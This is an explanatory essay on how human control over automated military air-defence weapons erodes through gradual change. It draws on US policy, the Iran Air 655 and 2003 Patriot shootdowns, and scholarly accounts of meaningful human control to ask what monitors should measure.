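# How human control over military AI erodes gradually, and how monitoring can detect it

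## What human control over a weapon means

Human control over a weapon is the power of people to decide whether it uses force, when, and against what. Armed forces have handed parts of that decision to machines for more than four decades, usually with an assurance that people remain in charge. The amount of control people actually have varies a great deal, and it can shrink while the wording of the assurance stays the same.

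### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The US Department of Defense, in *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists what the gun does by itself: it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. The US Navy tested the gun at sea in 1977, and production began the next year. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, explains that the gun is automated because it defends against threats that are seconds from impact and has to respond faster than a person can. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds.

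The gun has two main modes, which sailors set from a control panel. In manual mode, the computer finds an object, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor then fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer selects the threat, opens fire and assesses the result without further action by a sailor.

In manual mode, a human is in the loop, meaning the machine waits for a person to approve. In automatic mode, if a sailor watches the panel, ready to stop the gun, a human is on the loop, meaning the machine acts unless a person intervenes. If nobody is watching, or the missile is too close for the sailor to form a view before the gun fires, no human takes part in the decision about that missile, although a human did turn the switch to automatic. The gun, the radar and the crew are the same in all these cases, which differ only in the position of the switch and what the sailor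 can do in the time available.

About 40 militaries have fielded weapons of this general type since the early 1980s, by the count of Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the usual reason for turning the switch is that too many missiles are coming in at once for people to handle. One human decision then covers every shot until somebody switches back. That decision may be well informed if the ship is under attack on the open sea and the switch stays on for a few minutes. It would be a much poorer decision if the switch were left on for a week near civilian air traffic, but the wording in the ship's log could be the same in both cases.

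### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so the Phalanx in automatic mode meets the definition whether or not anyone is watching. The debate about control centres on the two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Letting a weapon steer itself or manage its own fuel raises few of the same worries.

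The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A munition that an officer launches at a column of enemy tanks she has identified is semi-autonomous. If she instead sends it out to look for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a particular group.

The line is clear as written, but it does not depend on how much a person knows at the moment of impact. Horowitz gives the example of a radar-homing missile, which he counts as semi-autonomous. A pilot launches it at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar, nobody supervises it afterwards, and the radar may turn out to be on the roof of a school. Usage is looser outside the directive. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous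 weapons" means.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) describes a weapon that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target but leaves an operator to decide whether to attack. She writes that such a weapon "is not autonomous per se", though some of its functions are. Under US policy, a weapon with no autonomous mode likewise does not need the special approval by senior officials that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. The directive does not cover software that is not a weapon system. CSIS, a Washington think tank, disputes that boundary in *Defining Autonomy*. It wants the department to treat the software that links finding a target to striking it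 as a weapon system in its own right.

The dispute is reasonable because a decision-support system can weaken control even when a person approves every strike. The software selects which objects appear on the screen and which facts appear beside them. The person can reject what is shown but cannot weigh evidence that the software left out. A higher volume of recommendations can also weaken control by leaving less time to review each one. Suppose that an officer receives 20 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 24 minutes for each. If a new version of the software produces 240, she has two minutes for each, and she still approves every one, as the rule requires. These figures are invented, but the time available per target shrinks in any unit whose output of targets grows faster than its staff.

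Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. An operator who has seen the software get a hundred recommendations right has good reason to trust the next one, and is therefore less likely to notice when it is wrong. Puscas lists both over-trust and under-trust among the inherent risks of working with autonomous systems, and argues that AI makes both worse. Article 36 (2015), a British organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, told members of Parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

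Horowitz shares part of this concern. In Schneider's summary, he sees less risk in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. But Horowitz also defends the automation that militaries already have. He argues that guided weapons are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War, and that commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have every incentive to make sure it works. His point about accuracy is fair, and less human control does not always bring more civilian deaths. But accuracy is not a substitute for control, because a crew that approves everything will not stop the machine when it is wrong. The incentive is also strongest where a failure endangers the crew itself, as with a missile heading for the ship. It is weaker where a mistake harms other people, such as those in the school under the radar.

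### Meaningful human control and appropriate judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy. A government spokesman, Lord Astor of Hever, had just told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, and this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles correctly.

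Article 36 concluded that a promise of human control, without more, excluded almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even for a weapon that then does everything else alone. Hence the adjective. For control to be meaningful the group named three requirements, and allowed that there might be others:

- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack know the context of the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and in the longer term.
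- Action: a person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The group tied all of this to individual attacks. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes multiple attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR later observed that people were using the phrase without this restriction, variously to mean control over weapon systems, critical functions or individual attacks. Philosophers and engineers have since developed competing theories of what makes control meaningful, which matter mainly when someone has to choose what to measure.

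Article 36 did not treat every automatic weapon as a violation. It acknowledged ship-mounted anti-missile systems, citing the Phalanx in a footnote, and set out the usual argument that they are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and limits where and for how long the system operates. It complained that the ministry had given no guidance on how to set those limits. Without such guidance, the group warned, automated weapons risked "a slippery slope towards less human control and greater weapon autonomy".

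The American phrase is slightly older. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the first version of the US Department of Defense's directive, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This differs from what Article 36 wanted. The weapon's design must make judgment possible, but the wording does not require anyone to exercise it in a given attack. It refers to the use of force in general, and the word "appropriate" lets the level of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, with no fixed minimum of human involvement in each attack. According to Horowitz, the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance on the use of force, based on treaty obligations, governs whether a person takes a substantive part in the decision.

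The flexibility is useful because a rule that a person must approve each shot would make the Phalanx unusable in the emergency for which the navy bought it. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless criticised the department for carrying the phrase over into the new directive without clarifying it. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, described the same wording as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The phrase may soon have more force at home too, as a Senate committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would write it into law, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That month, a presidential memorandum also ordered an update of the 2023 directive.

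"Appropriate" human control is hard to monitor because the word sets no clear minimum. If review time falls from ten minutes to ten seconds, an official can say that ten seconds is appropriate to the new circumstances, and no one could prove him wrong from the text alone. Article 36's requirements give an observer more to check, such as whether the operator knew why the software had proposed the target, but they do not set thresholds either.

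### Erosion and open delegation

Erosion of control is the loss of real human control through small changes that nobody presents as giving up control. It differs from open delegation, in which someone with authority hands a task to a machine, says so, and sets limits.

The 2023 directive gives a good example of open delegation. It exempts certain weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The Phalanx fits this description, although the directive does not name it. The exemption covers only local defence and only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, and officials are supposed to document that a weapon qualifies. Because the exemption has an author, a date and stated limits, anyone who thinks it too generous can quote it and criticise its terms.

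Erosion would look different on the same ship. Suppose the captain at first allows automatic mode only once a missile is in the air. After a near miss, the crew begins to switch it on whenever the ship passes a hostile coast. As these passages become more frequent, the crew starts leaving the gun in automatic because that is less trouble than switching back and forth. Later the sailor at the panel takes on a second console, because nothing ever happens at the first. Each step is sensible, and perhaps none would need approval from anyone above the captain. By the end nobody is really supervising the gun, and no document records a decision to stop supervising it.

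The directive offers some protection because it requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. The comparison is with the original approval, so many small modifications should count together if someone adds them up. But the list doesn't cover the operators or their working conditions. A second console, a shorter shift handover or a tenfold rise in recommendations alters the operator's control without changing anything on the list. The requirement also does little for the exempted guns, which never had a senior review to compare against.

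As early as 2013, Thomas Nash, then director of the campaign group Article 36, warned in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting fully autonomous weapons unless the government explained what it meant by human control. "Sleepwalking" describes gradual erosion better than it describes a deliberate change made quietly. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's drafters foresee systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Secret decisions and gradual erosion call for different kinds of detection, because a secret decision leaves a document that someone may obtain, whereas erosion may leave none.

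### The monitoring problem

Erosion is hard to see because the things outsiders usually check do not change. The rule still requires a person to approve, and someone still holds the post of operator or targeting officer. Asked about the revised doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could be true whether an officer spends 24 minutes on each target or two. To detect the difference, someone has to measure the work itself, starting early enough to have a baseline, a fixed earlier state with which to compare later measurements.

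It is unclear whether armed forces do this. For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it. The office that helps to teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some of them were at an early stage. The monitoring is also mainly of the technology. Checking whether a program still recognises tanks is a more familiar task than checking whether its users still verify its output, so the figures probably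 overstate how well human control is monitored.

Armed forces have used automatic modes longest in air defence, and that history shows how control shrinks in practice and therefore what a monitor should look for. The monitor then has to choose indicators, test operators, separate a real decline from chance, compare versions of doctrine, and keep records that survive a change of staff. Journalists, researchers and rival states must work from outside with much less access, and the limits of their evidence affect how much anyone can conclude.

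## How human control shrank in air defence

In the Second World War, gunners on American warships tracked enemy planes by hand. The Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance a plane would travel before the shell arrived, but a sailor still had to keep the plane in the sight and decide when to fire. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles later left less time to do this. After Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with low-flying missiles in 1967, arms makers in several countries developed weapons that could track targets, aim and fire by themselves, including the Phalanx. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) describe this history as a gradual loss of human control, and support the claim with a catalogue of weapons and a study of accidents.

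### A catalogue of 28 systems

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Hertfordshire University examined 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons such as the Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the upgrades over time and the functions it performs automatically. Where they could, they also recorded two proxies for human control: the time between detecting and attacking a target in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or attack at once.

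Five of the close-in systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly attack 36 targets at once. To stop such a system, an operator has those few seconds to notice the target, identify it, question the machine's assessment and act. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, mostly through a series of software updates. They consider the operator's remaining role both minimal and impossibly complex. An operator has little to do until the machine makes a mistake, and then has to recognise it almost at once.

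Part of this shift depends on how the operator's role is labelled. Bode and Watts describe an operator as "on the loop" even when the machine selects a target and waits for her approval, because she only reacts to targets the machine suggests. In the usual sense, she would be "in the loop". They add that at machine speed her approval can, in practice, become a veto with a time limit. That description is fair for a six-second decision, but less so if she has several minutes.

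The catalogue's sources also limit what it can establish. Bode and Watts drew on makers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, press reports and existing databases. They call their entries indicative rather than definite, because manufacturers may exaggerate what a weapon can do and ministries are unlikely to publish failed tests. More importantly, the catalogue describes only what weapons can do. Crews may seldom use the automatic mode, and their rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire, are mostly secret and change often. A shorter response time shows that a weapon can do more without its operator, but not that any particular crew had less control than the crew before it.

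The 28 systems are not a random sample either. Bode and Watts chose some because they had shot down airliners, and others because campaigners had called them unproblematic. An upgrade can also add to what operators know. For example, Thales, which makes the Crotale missile system, advertises an infrared camera that lets the crew see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

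Accidents fill some of these gaps because they can force militaries to disclose what operators saw and did. These disclosures show how supervision fails but not how often, since nobody has published a count of the cases in which an operator stopped a machine in time.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Both civilian and military aircraft used the Bandar Abbas airfield.

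Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, but people were responsible for identifying the type of aircraft, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter and, shortly before he fired, that it was descending. They also misread its speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

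The F-14 label probably came from a radio reply. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. An operator on the Vincennes received a type of reply that Iranian F-14s used. But the equipment accepted replies only from a certain area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the target. He had placed it over the airfield, so the reply may have come from another aircraft there.

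The false report of a descent is harder to explain. Bode and Watts trace it to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new number to match the one in use on another American ship, USS Sides, and the old number went to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but the official investigators could not satisfactorily explain the error.

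Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. He knew the plane had left an airfield with fighters on it, was coming straight at him and had not answered repeated warnings. A senior air defence officer could have checked its altitude on the system but did not. The Sides received the same radar data over a link between the ships. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane, and his specialists recognised its civilian code almost as the Vincennes fired its missiles. The data were therefore good enough for a correct judgement, but the crew of the Vincennes had to make theirs during a gun battle, on a ship that was turning hard and had one gun out of action.

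Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and thought none of these mistakes was critical. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile even without the F-14 label. Crowe was hardly neutral, since he had earlier told the public that the plane was diving outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how the inquiry contradicted him. But his argument draws attention to the rules Rogers was working under. In May 1987 the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had decided not to fire on an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. After that attack, the navy loosened its rules of engagement so captains no longer had to wait for an aircraft to fire first.

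The corrections focused on the screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays that show approaching targets and psychological testing of Aegis operators, and no one was disciplined. Crowe suggested that the large display could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which implies that it did not already. The navy also ran a seven-year research project and redesigned parts of the Aegis interface. Bode and Watts accept that these changes removed obvious sources of error, but they cite analysts who doubt that even the best crew could cope with so much data under stress.

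### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account of the shooting down of the Tornado. The plane was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

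The classification was wrong because the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those that Iraq was likely to fire. The crew could do little to check the result. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the airmen did not know about it.

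The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to identify false alarms. British investigators thought that if this crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The American explanation was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the attack, but it also listed the software, the training, the rules of engagement, the missing communications and the air route planning. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

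Accounts differ on how automatic the Patriot was. Bode and Watts write that the United States used it in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. In that mode, once an operator has set it to "ready", it can fire unless someone stops it. But Britain's Ministry of Defence describes a crew that checked the target and launched the missile. The ministry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. If the British description is right, a human was in the loop and made the decision that the procedure required, but had almost nothing to base it on except the machine's classification.

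Bode and Watts do not report what the crew that fired on the F-18 saw, but they quote a journalist with Patriot units who described screens that showed false targets and marked American aircraft with the symbol for ballistic missiles. On 25 March a battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery. The Patriot fired on targets 11 times during the invasion, and two of those targets, or 18 percent, were allied aircraft. The army called this rate unacceptable.

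After the shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before they could fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask. Crews also received slightly longer training of much the same kind as before. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would make a friendly plane less likely to fail to answer an IFF signal, but would not help a Patriot crew judge a plane that had not answered.

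### Flight 752 and MH17

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system mounted on a vehicle. Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on the highest alert. An Iranian general said the unit had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

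The Tor-M1's radar showed an object whose speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have suggested an airliner, according to one expert whom Bode and Watts cite. But the vehicle operated separately from the national radar network, so the crew had no reliable picture of other air traffic. Iranian officials said that the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for authorisation, and had about ten seconds to decide.

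It is unclear whether the system was in automatic or manual mode. Bode and Watts, advised by the air power analyst Justin Bronk, lean towards manual because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. The evidence is weaker than for the Tornado because it rests on outside analysts and on statements from Iranian officials, one of whom had first called a missile strike scientifically impossible. Bode and Watts record no later correction to the Tor-M1 or to how Iran uses it.

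Even less is known about how much control people had over the Buk system that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally consists of a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and launchers. In this case, a launcher seems to have operated alone, without the connections that would have helped its crew tell a civilian plane from a military one.

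### Machine error, human error and faulty division of work

A machine error is a wrong output, such as the Patriot's missile symbol. A human error is a wrong judgement by someone who had the right information and a reasonable chance to use it. A division of work is faulty when it assigns a person or a machine a task without the means to do it. Even a crew that follows every instruction can then cause a disaster.

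The Vincennes comes closest to plain human error, and contemporaries saw it that way. *Time*'s "Blaming Men Not Machines" reported that, in the leaked findings, "blame fell not on the machines but on the men" who operated them. Bode and Watts object that this verdict diverts attention from the design, and they are partly right. The area for IFF replies stayed over the airfield because the designers had relied on a busy operator to move it. But anyone who checked could see the altitude, and the captain of the Sides reached a better conclusion from the same data. More automation, such as a display that marked the airliner as climbing, might even have helped.

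In the Tornado case the machine clearly erred, but the crew was there to catch such errors, and the army had not given it the traffic picture, codes or training to do so. These correspond to what Bode and Watts regard as necessary for meaningful control: an understanding of the system, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to question the machine's output. The faulty division of work matters more than the misclassification, because no classifier is perfect and the next error will be a different one. In the case of Flight 752, the crew seems to have erred, if it was in manual mode, but the army had also left the decision to people who could not see civilian traffic or reliably reach their superiors.

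The distinction affects the remedy. The navy could redesign a confusing screen, and better training might help a crew that misreads a good one. But if a crew has no independent information, clearer symbols and more careful operators will help little. Investigators who stop at "human error" are likely to recommend training even when the crew lacks the information to do its task.

### How control wears away

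Only the Patriot case shows human control declining over time. Hawley and his colleagues documented the years between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Bode and Watts draw on this work to explain how erosion proceeds. The navy had little experience of Aegis in battle by 1988, and some senior members of the Vincennes crew were reportedly unfamiliar and uncomfortable with the computerised version of their jobs. Their problem was more a failure to acquire a skill than the loss of one. The public evidence on the Tor-M1 and the Buk covers a single day in each case.

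Human control began to shrink with a task that people could not do. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, the manufacturer gave the Patriot the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for a person to take part in each step of shooting one down. The army therefore used the automatic mode. Official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Iraqi missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall success rate below 9 percent, but by then the system had a reputation for success.

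That confidence led the army to assign less experienced people to the Patriot between the wars and to train them less, on the assumption that the machine would do the difficult part. The officer who made the decision on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training. The work itself also weakened the operators' grasp of events. Because they watched a machine direct the weapon instead of directing it themselves, they had little reason to keep track of the surrounding aircraft, and their attention drifted. Hawley's team named this lack of vigilance as a key factor in the shootdowns. They also argued that an operator who has nothing meaningful to do while the system works normally is unlikely to perform well when she suddenly has to take over.

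Speed then became the argument for delegating more. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that the speeds and reaction times of modern air defence left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Some of this pressure comes from faster enemy missiles, but some comes from earlier automation. When the machine completes its part in a few seconds, the operator becomes the slowest part of the system even if she is as quick as ever, and if she no longer follows the situation, she needs longer to form a view. Bode and Watts compare the process to a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is the least documented part of their account, because they cite no case in which an army automated a task on the grounds that its crews had lost the skill to do it.

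Finally, the new arrangement came to seem normal. Soldiers had reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and the IFF equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises. The army called the classification errors a software problem and repeatedly said that a technical fix was coming. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix the IFF defect properly. Meanwhile the law did not change. Since 1987 it has allowed American missile defences of this kind to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

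The army partly restored human control in 2003, so erosion can be reversed. But three people had died by then, and the new rule made the Patriot less useful against the ballistic missiles for which the army had automated it. The restored control went to an air force authority, which could be expected to know where its own planes were, rather than to the crew at the console, whose role hardly changed.

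### The theory that practice creates norms

International relations scholars define a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, and they have usually explained norms as products of public debate. For example, states argue for years over nuclear weapons, and most eventually accept limits on having or spreading them. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms can also emerge from how armed forces design, test and use weapons, before anyone has debated the matter.

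They distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as respect for human rights, from procedural norms about what works well in an organisation, such as efficiency, their main example. They worry that procedural norms can determine what fundamental ones mean in practice. Suppose air defence crews in many countries get used to having a few seconds for a veto because that suits the weapon. If diplomats later agree that humans must keep control over the use of force, this veto may already count as such control, although nobody ever argued that a few seconds are enough.

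Bode and Watts apply this theory to air defence. States had used automatic modes for decades before they began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons. The talks were mainly about future technology rather than the systems already in service. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control, wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to meet that standard. Bode and Watts take this as a sign that existing practice had already lowered expectations.

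The theory is plausible, but this evidence does not prove it. The campaign justified its view by saying that the weapons operate within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. It may have reached that view by considering the matter rather than by absorbing a habit from the armed forces. Stronger support would be evidence that officials or diplomats accepted a reduced human role because others already practised it. Bode and Huelss present their article as the outline of a research programme, and the later catalogue shows a pattern of automation but not how it influenced the people at the talks.

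### The case that states accepted automation openly

A defender of these weapons could reply that governments automated air defence openly, because missiles leave no time for anything else. Lord Astor had promised in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. In November 2014 he told the House of Lords more exactly that a human assessed every target in British operations. A human also acquired the target, except with a small number of defensive systems such as the Phalanx, where a person still had to authorise the release of weapons. The American directive's exemption for such systems is also public. The defender could add that automation saves lives, and that holding fire can be fatal too, as the 37 deaths on the Stark show.

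This reply is convincing for the close-in guns, which leave a sailor no time to deliberate, and Bode and Watts have no good answer to it. They do not try to compare the lives saved by automatic defences with the lives lost because of them. The dispute over the Patriot's success rate in 1991, with estimates from 79 percent to under 9 percent, suggests that the comparison would be difficult. But the attack on the Stark supports quick decisions more than automation, since the crew had watched the Iraqi jet for an hour.

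The reply is weaker for the accidents, in which the targets were all aircraft rather than missiles. In these cases, a lack of information did as much harm as a lack of time. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes, enough for someone to check an altitude. The Patriot crew had one minute and would probably have discovered their mistake if they had used more of it, although waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Of the crews whose time is known, only the one that shot down Flight 752 had just seconds, and according to the Iranian account even its operator was supposed to ask for permission first.

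Governments also openly accepted only part of what happened. They announced that machines would fire at incoming missiles, but they seem not to have announced that Patriot crews would have less experience and training, or that the army would go to war with IFF equipment that had failed in exercises. The decision to automate was therefore at least partly open delegation, while the decline in the crews' ability to supervise the machine fits the definition of erosion. Internal army papers might show that someone considered and accepted that decline, but Bode and Watts worked only from public sources.

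## Choosing what to measure

A log from the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have shown that a human decided to fire, but not that the crew had almost nothing to check the machine's classification against. To detect a loss of control, a monitor needs indicators, which are observable proxies for parts of that control. Examples are the time an operator spends on each recommendation and the number of consoles a sailor has to watch. Which indicators matter most depends on what makes human control meaningful, and there are several competing accounts of that.

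### The competing accounts

The broadest account is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon reacts to its surroundings, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. An armed force can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the weapon, for example its types of target, running time or search area. It can also limit the environment, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them away during the operation. Finally, it can have a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues think some combination of these measures is necessary.

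Limits on the weapon and the environment are fairly easy to monitor because settings, maps and orders record them. Supervision is harder to monitor because over-trust, under-trust and boredom leave no such record. After the Patriot shootdowns, the commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

A single supervisor is also rarely enough. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

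N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. A monitor could compare the actual crew size with the formula's result, although the formula doesn't account for how fast decisions arrive.

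Bode and Watts consider supervision decisive, because air defence systems already had limits on the weapon and the environment when they shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. They set three conditions for the person at the point of use:

- Functional understanding: she knows how the system selects targets and what its known weaknesses are, such as a tendency to misclassify certain tracks.
- Situational understanding: she knows enough about what is happening around the target.
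- Capacity to scrutinise: she can question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

She should also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions mandatory for every weapon. They regard strict training as necessary but "not a panacea", so a monitor who counts training hours still has to find out what the operators understand.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of human control that does not require anyone to watch the weapon during the attack. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for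 the outcome. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if an ambulance stopped beside the target. To meet the tracking condition, the weapon has to abort when the ambulance arrives, regardless of how many people are watching it.

Tracking is difficult to measure because it concerns situations that may never arise. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses a related definition by Johannes Himmelreich that is easier to test. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. A tester could run the same order through many simulated battles and count how often the result changes. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the commander also has to know that the real battlefield resembles the one she has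 in mind, and she can be less sure of this when the battlefield is crowded and changing fast.

Their own account is graded. They reject a single standard for all weapons and adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses between them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
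4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it behaves. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive gun that fires only at objects, and level 3 for an attack on a target that people had already chosen during planning. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm would count in favour of stricter control. No weapon could operate at level 5 unless the time and area were so narrow that people had, in effect, made the targeting decision.

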